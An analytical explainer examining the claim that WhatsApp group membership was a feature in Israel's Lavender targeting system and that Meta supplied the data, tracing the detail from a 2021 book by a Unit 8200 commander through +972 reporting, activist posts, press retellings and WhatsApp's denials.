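# The claim that WhatsApp group data fed Israel's Lavender targeting system

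## What Lavender is and what the claim says

Lavender is a machine-learning system that the Israeli army relied on to rate how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, according to Israeli intelligence officers who used it. The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed the system on 3 April 2024 in an investigation for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Abraham wrote in one sentence of the investigation (the "+972 report" from here on) that being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's rating. The software engineer Paul Biggar and others turned that sentence into an accusation that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, gives user data to the Israeli military. WhatsApp denied the accusation.

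The claim that WhatsApp data fed Lavender contains three propositions, which people often run together:

- A 2021 book by an Israeli intelligence commander proposed shared WhatsApp groups as a sign of militancy.
- Lavender used that sign.
- Meta supplied the data.

None of these propositions follows from the one before it, because a commander can recommend a method that his army never adopts, and an army can find out who belongs to a group without help from the company that runs the app. They also require different evidence. Anyone can check the first against a printed text. The second is about how a secret system works, so it depends on the word of people who have worked with it. Evidence for the third would have to come from Meta, the army, or someone who saw data pass between them.

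### How Lavender works, according to the +972 report

Abraham (2024) reports in *'Lavender'* that after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. According to the article, officers had previously built a case against each target by hand. That was feasible for a few dozen senior commanders, but the new policy covered tens of thousands of people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war.

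Lavender was software that produced a list of names by rating people. The army gave it data on known operatives of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and the software learned which features, or recorded characteristics, they had in common. It then looked for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one of them a rating from 1 to 100. According to Abraham, a high rating takes several incriminating features, so membership of one WhatsApp group would not normally put a person on the list.

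The army marked a person as a possible target if their rating was above a threshold, which officers changed. B. said that on days when they were short of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold because their superiors kept demanding more. At its peak the system produced 37,000 potential targets, but B. added that the number changed all the time, depending on where the army set the threshold for a "Hamas operative". When the threshold was low, the lists began to include police officers and civil defense staff. The figure of 37,000 is therefore the number of people rated above a changing threshold at one time, not a count of militants.

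About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged that it had been right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the reasons behind each name. The 90% figure does not measure how many militants the system missed. If the same rate held for all 37,000 marked people, about 3,700 would have been on the list by mistake.

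The true number could have been higher, for two reasons. A sample reflects the threshold in use at the time, and lowering the threshold adds people who resemble the known operatives less closely. The result also depends on how the checkers defined affiliation. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the training data included civil defense workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, people he did not consider militants. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

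Abraham's sources also said that Lavender sometimes mistakenly flagged militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned. According to B., most of the errors happened because a target had handed his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

The human check that followed could hardly catch these errors. It rested on the assumption that the armed groups' military wings have no women. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm that the person was a man, so a civilian man flagged in error would pass.

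All of this rests on six unnamed intelligence officers who, Abraham writes, served during the war and had first-hand involvement with AI-generated targets. Only four of them gave the 37,000 figure, and the 20 seconds is B.'s description of his own work. Dwoskin (2024), in *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, reported that analysts took anywhere from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommended target. That Washington Post investigation drew on more than a dozen people, three of whom described Lavender's scores. It supports the +972 report that the army loosened its checks. Two people said that at the start of the war the army cut the required corroboration for a Lavender prediction from two pieces of human-derived intelligence to one. Another said that at certain times officers had to confirm only that the target was male. The 20-second review is best taken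 as the fast end of a practice that varied. Many of the Post's sources were also anonymous, so an outsider cannot tell whether the two groups overlap.

More insiders have spoken since. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, describe interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, for a documentary that premiered in Venice in September 2026. These interviews add less to the testimony than one would expect from 24 soldiers, because Abraham conducted both investigations and had already published some of the film's testimonies in earlier articles. The army rejected the soldiers' accounts, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026).

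### The 2023 lecture and the army's denial

One important piece of evidence comes from a talk rather than from anonymous sources. In February 2023, eight months before the war, an officer identified in the press only as "Col. Yoav" spoke at Tel Aviv University's AI Week. He headed the data science and AI center of Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit. The Jerusalem Post quoted his outline of the method: take "original subgroups", calculate their close circle of personal connections, calculate relevant features, rank the results, determine thresholds, and use intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm. He said that new digital methods had helped to produce 200 new targets during the fighting in Gaza in May 2021. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him describing a system that finds "dangerous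 people" from a list of people already incriminated. He said the system did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks.

The advocacy group Human Rights Watch (HRW) studied the presentation and recognized a technique called positive-unlabeled learning. An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both kinds. A spam filter, for instance, is trained on messages that people have marked as spam or as legitimate. An army searching for militants has a list of people it believes are militants, but no confirmed answers for the rest of the population. In positive-unlabeled learning, the people on the list are the "positives" and everyone else is "unlabeled", a mixture of civilians and unidentified militants. The algorithm learns what distinguishes the positives from the unlabeled people and scores each unlabeled person by resemblance to the positives. The computer scientist Rainer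 Rehak, who co-wrote a paper on Lavender, gave the same account in an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). He said the software computes a person's statistical similarity to the known cases and converts it to the scale of 1 to 100.

To turn a person's likeness to known militants into a probability, the designers need further assumptions, chiefly about how many militants the population contains, which cannot be established from the unlabeled data alone. The method also works well only if the known militants resemble the unknown ones. B.'s remark that Israel had not tracked junior operatives gives a reason to doubt this, because those were exactly the people the army wanted to find, and a list drawn up before the war probably leaned toward their seniors. HRW judged the process more harshly, saying that it relies heavily on guesswork because so many data points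 are unconfirmed.

HRW believes that the tool in the lecture was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The dates fit, since Dwoskin's sources said that the army developed Lavender in 2020 and Yoav dated the first use of his system to May 2021. However, Abraham wrote that the army developed Lavender to create human targets in the war that began in October 2023. Both systems follow the same sequence of known militants, features, ranking and threshold, so they were probably closely related even if they were separate programs.

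The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes the whole account. In a written reply to the Guardian, it said that the "system" was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It denied using any AI that identifies militants or that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and said that analysts must examine each target independently. A spokesperson gave +972 and Local Call a similar response, calling the software an auxiliary tool for officers.

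The denial is hard to reconcile with the lecture because it covers prediction, and ranking people by their likeness to known militants in order to find new ones is prediction in any ordinary sense. The denial that software "identifies" operatives could be read narrowly, to mean that software only suggests names and an analyst makes the identification. Yoav himself stressed that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". The army might also have stopped using the tool between February 2023 and April 2024, but it did not say so in its reply. The lecture is therefore stronger evidence than the denial on whether Israel had built this kind of software. It cannot show how officers treated the ratings once the war had begun, and the public still depends on anonymous testimony for that. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, says that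 nobody outside the army can fully judge the reported claims unless it opens its systems to inspection.

### Why one feature is weak evidence

Yoav's outline included a step for calculating a person's close circle, and a shared chat group is one possible record of a connection. To illustrate how much a shared group would reveal, suppose that 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people are militants, and that 60% of militants and 2% of everyone else share a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Every number in this example except the population is invented.

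The sign then picks out 18,000 militants (60% of 30,000) and 45,400 other people (2% of 2,270,000). The share of flagged people who are militants is

18,000 ÷ (18,000 + 45,400) ≈ 28%.

So nearly three in four people with the sign are not militants, even though the sign is 30 times as common among militants as among others. This is because the others outnumber the militants by about 76 to 1, so even a small percentage of them is a lot of people. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The result is also sensitive to the 2% figure, which would be difficult to measure. If 5% of ordinary residents shared a group with a known militant, such as a family or neighborhood chat, only about 14% of those flagged would be militants.

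The sign still raises the chance that a person is a militant from 1.3%, the share in the whole population, to 28%, which is why a system like Lavender combines many features. If 30% of militants and 3% of everyone else also have a second invented sign, unrelated to the first, then 5,400 militants and 1,362 others have both, and militants make up 80% of the people with both.

Real features are usually related. A militant's brother may be in the same family chat, live at the same address and use a phone the militant once owned, so these signs may reflect only that they are brothers. If 15% of the non-militants with the first sign also had the second, instead of 3%, only 44% of people with both would be militants. War also changes how informative a sign is. One of Abraham's sources observed that Palestinians change phones all the time in wartime, so changing phones means little then, even if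 it might have stood out before the war.

### Metadata and encryption

The feature in question requires only metadata, meaning data about a communication other than its content, such as who contacted whom, when, and who belongs to a group. WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipients read a message, but this does not by itself rule out the army having had the metadata.

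Encryption hides what people write, but WhatsApp must still deliver each group message to every member's phone, and delivery leaves traces. The Intercept's *This Undisclosed WhatsApp Vulnerability Lets Governments See Who You Message* compares an observer of this traffic to someone watching a mail carrier with a sealed envelope, who can see where the letter goes but can't read it. According to an internal WhatsApp security assessment that the outlet obtained, governments could work out who belonged to private groups this way, though the conversations remained secure. Meta called the problem theoretical.

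WhatsApp's encryption therefore does not prove that Lavender lacked group data. The presence of group data in Lavender would not prove that Meta supplied it either, since someone observing the network might have collected it without the company's knowledge.

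## Where the WhatsApp detail comes from

In the +972 report, the WhatsApp detail appears in a passage about *The Human-Machine Team* (2021), a book on military AI by Y.S., who commanded Unit 8200 when the report was published. The passage follows Abraham's explanation of how Lavender rates people. Abraham writes that Y.S. argues for such a system "without referencing Lavender by name" and gives a short guide to building a "target machine", which Abraham calls "similar in description to Lavender". In a sentence that others later quoted, Abraham writes that the guide includes several examples of features that can increase a person's rating, "such as being in a Whatsapp group with a known militant", changing cell phones every few months and changing addresses frequently.

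The examples in that sentence come from the guide. Abraham does not write that Lavender uses them, and he does not attribute the WhatsApp example to any of his six officers. A hurried reader could easily miss this, because the preceding paragraphs are about Lavender and use the same words, "features" and "rating". Abraham also encourages the connection by going on to introduce the 2023 lecture by Unit 8200's head of data science as another occasion on which a senior commander "hinted at" machines like Lavender.

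### The passage in the 2021 book

The title page credits "Brigadier General Y.S." Abraham reported that five sources in Unit 8200 had confirmed that Y.S. was their commander, and that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz had reported the same. Human Rights Watch names him as Yossi Sariel. The initials match, and the copyright page of the English edition gives a contact email that begins with "Yossi", so there is little reason to doubt the identification.

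Y.S. wrote the book during a year of study at the National Defense University in Washington. His main example of an enemy is Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, not Hamas. He writes that Hezbollah has more than 100,000 rockets and hides the launchers among civilian homes in towns and villages. To destroy them in a war, Israel would need a very long list of locations and would have to keep it up to date. He asks the reader to imagine 80,000 targets ready before the fighting starts and 1,500 new ones each day of the war.

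He argues that people could not produce such a list on their own. The first 80,000 targets would occupy thousands of investigators for years, and within weeks or months the army would no longer know which were still relevant. Adding staff once the war had begun would not help enough. He calls this a "human bottleneck" and says it occurs both when analysts locate targets and when officers approve them. He proposes a team of investigators and machines that would make "mutual decisions".

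The guide that Abraham summarized is a case study in the third chapter. Y.S. goes through the usual steps of machine learning: gather data, prepare it, choose a model, train it, test it on new data, adjust it and use it to make predictions. He compares the method to the way Facebook suggests friends. He says a match of 70% or 80% is usually good enough at the testing stage.

Y.S. gives the WhatsApp example while discussing how to choose a model, where he describes two options. One model would rely on a few strong features from classified data that connect pieces of information to places on a map. The other would combine hundreds or even thousands of small features. His first three examples of small features are "people who are with a Hezbollah member in a WhatsApp group", frequent changes of phone, and frequent changes of address. He writes that the second model's power would come from the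 number and variety of its features. He thinks it is best to use both kinds of feature together.

The first proposition is therefore true. An Israeli intelligence commander did recommend in print using shared WhatsApp groups as a sign, though as one weak sign among a great many. But Abraham's summary differs from the passage in two ways. He replaced "a Hezbollah member" with "a known militant", which makes an example about Lebanon sound general. He also wrote that the features increase "an individual's rating", but the machine in this case study searches for places rather than rating individuals. In the last step, Y.S. has it suggest new sites in Lebanon where rocket launchers may be hidden and determine whether fighters are manning them. Presumably a person's ties to Hezbollah would draw attention to his house or land, but Y.S. does not explain how the machine would use membership in a chat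 group to locate a launcher.

Some of Abraham's quotations from the book also differ slightly from the English edition, perhaps because they were translated into Hebrew for Local Call and then back into English. Those differences are harmless, but the change from launchers to people makes the guide look more like Lavender than it is.

In fairness to Abraham, the next case study in the same chapter is much closer to Lavender, because its method also starts from known cases and looks for similar people. It covers "lone-wolf" attackers, people who decide on their own to stab someone or drive into a crowd, and Y.S. recalls a wave of such attacks in Israel in October 2015. Intelligence staff begin with the characteristics of past attackers and work with machines to build a profile of potential ones. The machine then searches a large body of data for specific suspects, and people check those suspects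 and decide what to do. Y.S. writes that the method was already in use and had helped to prevent "tens of lone-wolf terror attacks every month".

However, Y.S. lists no features for the real system, which finds people. The book's list of features is for an imagined machine that finds launchers. Combining the two gives something very like Lavender. That is a reasonable guess about how Unit 8200 worked, but Y.S. does not make the connection himself.

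The dates don't show whether Y.S. had Lavender in mind. One of his notes cites a Pentagon strategy document from February 2019, so he was still working on the guide then or later. The Washington Post's sources said the army developed Lavender in 2020. Y.S. could have drafted the guide before Lavender existed, in which case it may have been a plan for Lavender, a description of older tools, or a textbook example.

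### What the officers said about Lavender's data

The officers are the only people in the +972 report who had used Lavender, and they described its data in broad terms. The information came from mass surveillance of most of Gaza's residents. Beyond that, Abraham's account of their testimony refers repeatedly to "communication". Lavender sometimes flagged police officers and civil defense workers because their communication patterns resembled those of known operatives. The source who objected to using civil defense workers as training data said that learning from their communication profiles made the software more likely to pick out other civilians who communicated in similar ways.

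In his article, Abraham does not explain what a communication profile contained. It might have recorded whom a person called, how often and at what times of day. It might also have included chat groups.

One source said that nobody could fully rely on the automatic matching of phone numbers to people, since people in wartime lose their phones or give them to a friend or a wife. B., the senior officer, said that it does not take long to tell whether a voice is male or female, which suggests that officers checked a target's sex by listening to him, presumably on intercepted calls. The sources also described errors caused by shared names and nicknames and by phones that had changed hands, which one would expect from software that matches records to people.

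One source mentioned features and called each of them inaccurate, but his examples were a person who helps Hamas without a salary and a person who has left Hamas. He was questioning who should count as a member, and his examples don't show what kinds of data Lavender used.

This testimony makes it plausible that Lavender used WhatsApp groups, since a system built on communication patterns would have a use for them, but it does not show that Lavender did. The officers' accounts would read much the same if the army had only call records. The officers could still have spoken of communication profiles, and a phone that passed from a militant to his brother would still have misled the software, because the militant's old calls would now count against the brother. If Lavender did include WhatsApp groups, the brother might have inherited those as well.

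### Abraham's interview with CBC

The best evidence that the WhatsApp detail describes Lavender itself comes from an interview Abraham gave on 8 April 2024, five days after he published the article. He told Jayme Poisson, host of the Canadian public broadcaster's podcast *Front Burner*, that his investigation rested on the six officers, the 2021 book, and Palestinians who had talked to him about particular strikes (CBC Radio, *Israel accused of using AI to choose Gaza targets*, 2024).

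Poisson then asked him how Lavender identifies targets. Abraham answered that it rates people on a list of features, which he described as very small signs that someone might belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, such as "being in a WhatsApp group with another militant" or changing phones or addresses every few months. In the article, these examples came from a book, but Abraham now gave them as examples of what Lavender looked for and did not say who had told him this.

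He may have known more than he printed. He had interviewed six people who had worked with AI-generated targets, one of whom had also worked with the team that trained Lavender, so he could have asked what the features were. He also told Poisson that the article had gone through Israel's military censor, who had barred him from publishing certain things. He was explaining why he couldn't describe how another program, Where's Daddy?, detects that a target has come home, but the censor could have cut details about Lavender too. If he couldn't attribute a feature to the army, he could still have told readers about it by quoting a book that was already on sale. He also went slightly beyond the article when he told Poisson that the signs can raise or lower a rating, since the article mentions only increases.

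He may instead have carried the book's examples over to Lavender, and the interview gives good reasons to think so. The three signs he named are the three in the book, in the same order. Someone who had heard about Lavender's features from its users would probably have named at least one that was not in the book. His "very small signs" also resemble the "small, diverse features" of Y.S. He did not need an informant to know that any system of this kind could include signs that lower a rating.

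His attributions suggest the same thing. He credited his definition of Lavender to the military sources he had spoken with, and he said intelligence officers had explained to him how a data science team had fed the system information about suspected militants. He gave the WhatsApp example between those two statements, without a source and with the looser wording "could be, for example".

Abraham was therefore probably borrowing the book's examples to illustrate a machine he believed to be of the same type. He may have been right about Lavender, and people on podcasts don't usually cite sources for their examples. But the interview adds little to the article's evidence. The WhatsApp example would count as testimony about Lavender only if it came from an officer, and Abraham did not say that it did.

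### Later accounts

Human Rights Watch (HRW) discussed Lavender's features in September 2024, in the same question-and-answer document where it analyzed the 2023 lecture. It wrote that, without access to the system, nobody can fully know which data points raise a person's score. It said Sariel's book "may provide some insight", and described the sign more generally than he had, as membership of a chat group with someone the army already links to a militant group. Like Abraham, HRW left out Hezbollah and the rocket launchers. HRW's reading supports the claim that the sign is in the book, but it is not a second source on Lavender, because HRW relied on the same pages as Abraham.

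How much the book reveals depends on how closely Unit 8200 followed its commander's ideas. There is some reason to think it followed them, since the system in the 2023 lecture also used a person's close connections. But the army could have found those connections from phone contacts or call records instead of chat groups, and Y.S. recommended phone contacts as data in the same case study.

HRW also points out that in this type of machine learning, the designers supply large quantities of data and the algorithm establishes which kinds are useful. Y.S. describes a similar process, in which the designers check during training whether the features work and can give the stronger ones more priority after testing. The army could therefore have fed group membership into Lavender and found that it made almost no difference once the software had a person's phone contacts. In that case Lavender would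 have had WhatsApp data, but sharing a group would not have raised anyone's rating by much. Even a leaked list of inputs would not show whether this happened unless it also gave the weight the trained system assigned to each.

Sada Social, a Palestinian digital rights group, made a firmer claim. According to the American news site Common Dreams, the group said it had found that Lavender uses WhatsApp data to select targets. The group may not have had a new witness or document, because its statement refers to "reports" it had monitored. That sounds like published coverage, and the most prominent published source for the detail was Abraham's article. Common Dreams attributed the WhatsApp example to the commander's guidebook.

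The army's denial does not help confirm or refute the WhatsApp detail. The army denied the entire account of Lavender without saying what information about a person, from WhatsApp or anywhere else, the software shows an officer.

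## How the detail became an accusation against Meta

Biggar, the founder of the activist group Tech for Palestine, published a blog post called *Meta and Lavender* in April 2024, within about two weeks of the +972 report. He wrote that Israel was killing people for being in the same WhatsApp group as a suspected militant, and asked where the army was getting the data. Much of the press coverage that followed drew on this post.

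### Biggar's argument

Biggar starts from the second proposition, stating as fact that one input to Lavender is whether a person shares a WhatsApp group with a suspected member of Hamas. In a footnote, he quotes Abraham's sentence beginning "Included in this guide" but leaves out the words before it, which place the guide in the 2021 book, and he never mentions the book. Someone who read only the post would probably take "this guide" to be documentation for Lavender.

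He then raises the third proposition as a question. He asks "Is WhatsApp sharing it?" and says he wants to focus on whether the army gets the information from Meta. A few paragraphs later he asks why Meta is "so happy to share metadata about group membership with Israel", though nothing in between shows that Meta shared anything. In those paragraphs he argues that providing the data makes Meta complicit in the killings, which assumes that Meta provided it, and he criticizes how the company moderates pro-Palestinian posts, which is a separate issue.

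Biggar links the supposed sharing to three senior Meta figures' ties to Israel. Guy Rosen, the chief information security officer, is Israeli and served in Unit 8200. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave $125,000 to Zaka, an Israeli emergency-response group. Sheryl Sandberg, the former chief operating officer, then still on the board, had run a public campaign that Biggar considers Israeli propaganda. He concludes that these ties help explain why the army "is able to get this information from WhatsApp".

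Even if Biggar is right about all three people, their ties do not show that Meta handed over any data, since the ties would exist either way. At most they suggest a motive. A transfer would also need someone to extract the records, a way to send them and someone in the army to receive them, and Biggar offers no witness or document for any of this. Rosen would be an obvious person to question if evidence of a transfer emerged, but his military service is not such evidence.

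The post works better as a demand for answers. Biggar recognizes that group membership is metadata, so Meta can't settle the matter by pointing out that it can't read messages. WhatsApp confirms on its privacy page that it knows which phone numbers belong to which group, because it has to deliver messages to them. Meta therefore holds the kind of data Y.S. recommended using, and is much better placed than any outsider to say whether it gave any to Israel.

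Biggar ends with seven questions for the company. He first asks whether Meta provided information, including training data, used by Lavender or by two other Israeli targeting programs, which the company could answer with a yes or no. He also asks how Meta will stop governments from using private information to kill WhatsApp users, and why it had not yet published its transparency report for the second half of 2023. Two of the questions assume that Meta shared information, since he asks what its leaders knew about the sharing and whether the company will now end Israel's access. But the first question is fair even if one doubts that Lavender used WhatsApp groups.

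Biggar was soon more careful about Meta's role. The Turkish news agency Anadolu interviewed him for *Is WhatsApp putting Palestinians at risk of being killed in Gaza?* (2024), which the news site Middle East Monitor published on 30 April. He still called it a "fact" that Israel was getting WhatsApp data, but he said it was unclear whether Meta was providing it directly. He raised the possibility that former members of Unit 8200 who worked at Meta were passing it on. That would be a leak by employees, perhaps without the company's knowledge, so the post's question about why Meta was "so happy" to share the data would no longer make sense.

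### How the claim changed in the retelling

Middle East Monitor had covered the post by 19 April, in an article that Yerepouni News reprinted. It called sharing a group with a suspected militant "a major determining factor" in how Lavender identifies people. Biggar had called it one input, and Y.S. had put it among hundreds or thousands of small features. The article also referred to Meta's "apparent sharing of WhatsApp users' data and private messages". Neither Abraham nor Biggar had written that Meta shared messages. That accusation is much more serious, because it would mean that WhatsApp's encryption did not work as the company says.

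The next day, Arab News published *WhatsApp being used to target Palestinians through Israel’s Lavender AI system* (2024). The article's first sentence includes the word "allegedly", but the headline does not. A line under the headline credits a "new report", although Biggar had only reread an old one. Arab News added that six intelligence officers had corroborated Abraham's revelation, but did not mention that Abraham had not attributed the WhatsApp example to any of them. It was more cautious than Biggar's post about Meta's role, writing that the company might be complicit "knowingly or unknowingly".

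On the same day, Egypt Today (2024) reported that Biggar attributed the army's ability to get WhatsApp data to the three executives' ties, without noting that nobody had established that the army could do this. On 22 April, the Turkish broadcaster TRT World published *Is Meta culpable in Israel’s killing of tens of thousands of Palestinians?* (2024), in which Biggar says that Lavender was "probably" trained on data from WhatsApp groups. The article then describes an imaginary group of overworked paramedics and doctors, any of whom could have become a target just by being in it. But Abraham had reported that a high rating requires several incriminating features.

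Sada Social called for an investigation on 18 May 2024. The headline of its statement in Al-Quds' *Sada Social calls for an immediate investigation* (2024) refers to "the leak of WhatsApp meta data to the Israeli army", as if the leak were already established. The headline of Qatar Tribune's *Palestinian rights group calls for investigation into Meta’s data leaks* repeated that presumption. Sada Social wanted an independent board to investigate, presumably the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions and which is not well suited to tracing a secret transfer of data. Sada Social also complained that WhatsApp had blocked more than 670 Palestinian numbers since the war began, most of them belonging to journalists and users in Gaza. The blocking may well have harmed those people, but it doesn't show that WhatsApp gave their data to anyone.

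Some outlets reported the claim more carefully. Common Dreams attributed the WhatsApp example to the commander's guide, noted that Israel might have obtained WhatsApp data without Meta's help, and printed the company's denial. Anadolu gave the book's title and quoted the relevant passage from Abraham. But *Israel is using surveillance technology to subjugate and target Palestinians*, published by Global Voices in October 2024, still listed sharing a WhatsApp group with a suspect as one of Lavender's criteria, without qualification.

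Biggar's own organization, Tech for Palestine, published one of the more careful versions later in 2024. *Is Meta Complicit in Israel's AI-Powered Genocide?* names the book, calls the shared group "one possible criteria" and acknowledges that Lavender's parameters have not been disclosed. It says that Meta would be complicit "if" it had provided the data. Tech for Palestine also asked anyone with insight into the use of WhatsApp data to write to its tip line, which suggests that it did not yet have a witness or a document.

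### What WhatsApp denied in 2024

WhatsApp answered the accusation in a statement to Middle East Monitor, which the site added to its article on 19 April 2024. WhatsApp gave Anadolu nearly the same text. The statement makes several points, and some rule out much more than others.

WhatsApp's statement that "we have no information that these reports are accurate" describes only what the company knew. It would be true even if the army had collected group data without the company noticing, and WhatsApp did not say whether it had looked. Meta could hardly know what goes into an Israeli military system, so the statement makes sense as a reply to the claim that Lavender used WhatsApp data. But Meta should be able to confirm or deny from its own records that it supplied the data, so the statement is an odd reply to that claim.

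The statement "WhatsApp has no backdoors" means that the company has not built a hidden way into its system for governments or anyone else. But Meta would not need a backdoor to disclose who belongs to a group, because WhatsApp already has that information. An army would not need one either if it could get the information from someone's phone.

The most important part of the statement is "we do not provide bulk information to any government". Lavender reportedly rated nearly everyone in Gaza, and a file listing the group memberships of 2.3 million people would be bulk information. If the statement is true, Meta did not hand over such a file.

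WhatsApp did not define "bulk", however, and the army could have computed the sign from much less data. To find everyone who shares a group with a known militant, it would need only the member lists of the known militants' groups. If 500 known militants each belonged to 10 groups of 40 people (invented numbers), the lists would have up to 500 × 10 × 40 = 200,000 entries, many of them repeats. An agency could in principle collect them through 500 requests about named accounts, and WhatsApp might not regard any of those requests as bulk. None of the accusers has offered evidence that Israel did this.

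In the rest of the statement, WhatsApp said that it reviews law enforcement requests according to applicable law and international standards, including human rights, and that Meta's transparency reports cover the "limited circumstances" in which governments have asked for WhatsApp information. It thereby acknowledged that it gives governments some data. It did not say whether Israel had asked about people in Gaza or what Israel had received. On Biggar's question about the missing transparency report, WhatsApp said that the next one would appear the following month, "on time".

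Biggar told TRT World that a concerned company would have announced a full audit of its policies, staff and systems. An audit could find a leak that WhatsApp's spokespeople did not know about. The denial of bulk disclosure still has some value as evidence, because it is specific, the company repeated it, and a current or former employee who knew it was false could expose it. Some Meta employees were already unhappy enough to talk to The Intercept about WhatsApp's vulnerabilities. Their silence about a transfer is only weak evidence against one, because few people would have known about it. Tech for Palestine's summary of The Intercept's reporting said that Meta "may not have provided WhatsApp data directly".

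### What governments can get by asking

WhatsApp does hold group data that it can disclose. Its *Privacy Policy* tells users that their groups "get associated with your account information". According to a January 2025 copy of WhatsApp's *Guide for Law Enforcement*, American investigators can use a subpoena to get basic details such as a user's name, IP address and last-seen date. A court order can add the numbers that a user has blocked. For "group information" and the user's address book, investigators need a search warrant, which requires probable cause.

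The guide does not define "group information", so it is unclear whether this includes the phone numbers of the other members. It says that WhatsApp can't process overly broad requests and that each request must give an account number. To compel WhatsApp to disclose the contents of an account, foreign authorities may have to use a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which countries help each other obtain evidence. An agency that followed these rules would have to request data one account at a time.

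In an emergency, Meta may voluntarily give data to law enforcement without legal process if it believes in good faith that someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to its *Government Requests for User Data*. Hamas was holding hostages in Gaza after 7 October 2023, so an Israeli request about an account there could plausibly have qualified. Meta would have had little way of knowing whether an agency later used the same records to choose targets.

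WhatsApp can also start collecting data about a user after a government asks. *Lawful Interception of Communication by Security and Intelligence Organizations*, by the law professor Michael Geist (2024), says that once WhatsApp approves a request, it records whom the user contacts, when, and from which IP address. A company spokesperson confirmed to ProPublica, for *How Facebook Undermines Privacy Protections for Its 2 Billion WhatsApp Users*, that WhatsApp responds to orders to report in real time "who a specific person is messaging".

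Every six months, Meta publishes the number of government requests for user data from each country and the share for which it disclosed at least some data. Worldwide, governments made 374,516 requests in the first half of 2025, and Meta supplied data in about 79% of cases, according to the data site Voronoi. For Israel, Global Security Mag's *Meta received over 800k user data requests from governments in 2022* gives a rate of 60.50 accounts per 100,000 people in 2022. Only the United States and Germany had higher rates. At that rate, Israel, with a population of about 9.5 million, would have requested data on roughly 5,700 accounts that year. Later Israeli totals would be more relevant to the war, but they are also published with a delay. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) postponed the figures for the second half of 2025 to the next round of reports.

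Even if all 5,700 accounts had belonged to WhatsApp users in Gaza, they would have covered only about 0.25% of the population. The army could not have learned which groups everyone was in from ordinary requests on that scale. It could have learned the groups of a few thousand selected people, but Meta's figures can't show whether that happened because they combine Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Meta's other services. (Geist presents Canada's 1,149 legal requests and 1,710 emergency requests in the first half of 2022 as requests to WhatsApp, but they appear to be totals for all of Meta's apps.) The figures also don't show which agency made a request, what it received or what it did with the data. If the Israeli police obtained a suspect's records and passed them to the army, Meta's figures would include only the police request.

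Treaty requests are even harder to trace. Meta says it can't count them precisely, because they arrive as American warrants or court orders that don't always mention the treaty. Some Israeli requests for group information may therefore appear in the American total. A sharp rise in Israel's own total after October 2023 would be equally hard to interpret, since an attack on that scale leads to many ordinary criminal investigations. The figures also wouldn't include any data that an employee had secretly copied for the army.

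### The accusation after 2024

On 17 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, Iranian state television urged people to delete WhatsApp and alleged that the app gathered user information to send to Israel. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, noted that the broadcaster gave no specific evidence. This was the third proposition without Lavender or the book, applied to a different country. The allegation adds nothing to the evidence about Gaza. The Iranian authorities had also banned WhatsApp during the mass protests of 2022 and lifted the ban only in late 2024.

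WhatsApp replied that it did not track users' precise location and that "we don't keep logs of who everyone is messaging". It also repeated that it gives no government bulk information. The statement about logs rules out records on "everyone", but not on particular users. On its privacy page, WhatsApp says that it can see who is messaging whom once it has identified a case of abuse, and that it sometimes receives legal orders for this information. The statement also concerns messages, while the sign in Y.S.'s book is group membership. WhatsApp has a member's number on the group's list even if that person never writes in the group. The reply can therefore be true and still leave open whether WhatsApp disclosed who was in a group.

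Alomar wrote in *WhatsApp security questioned as Israel remains the only known actor to hack it* that WhatsApp sued the Israeli spyware company NSO Group in 2019 over an attack on more than 1,400 users. The lawsuit does not prove that Meta would not help Israel, because a company can sue a private firm for breaking into its app and still answer requests from that firm's government. Citing it as proof would have the same weakness as Biggar's argument from the executives' ties.

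By 2026 some writers were treating the matter as settled. In February, Sayid Marcos Tenorio wrote in Middle East Monitor that "merely being in a WhatsApp group" was enough to put a person on an execution list. This contradicts the +972 report he relies on, as does TRT World's suggestion about paramedics and doctors. He also wrote that platforms feed databases open to intelligence services through "formal cooperation, legal pressure or the exploitation of vulnerabilities". He did not say which applied to WhatsApp in Gaza, although Meta would be a willing partner in the first case and a victim in the last.

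There is better evidence that Meta has acted on other Israeli requests in wartime. The Intercept (2026) reported in June, based on internal company records, that Israel had asked Meta to take down Facebook and Instagram posts about its war with Iran, including posts that mourned Iran's supreme leader or showed missile impacts. Meta complied in some cases. But the Israeli government could already see these posts, and removing them would not have revealed to the army who was in anyone's WhatsApp groups.

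## How Israel could learn who is in a WhatsApp group

To use the sign that Y.S. proposed, an army needs the member lists of groups that contain a known militant. Meta has those lists, but so does every member of the groups, who can open a group's information page in WhatsApp and see who else belongs to it, usually by phone number.

The army would therefore need to access only a few phones. If it could read 200 militants' phones, each in 10 groups with 50 other members (all invented numbers), it would get up to 100,000 entries from the groups' member lists. If half were duplicates, the remaining 50,000 people would be about 2% of Gaza's population.

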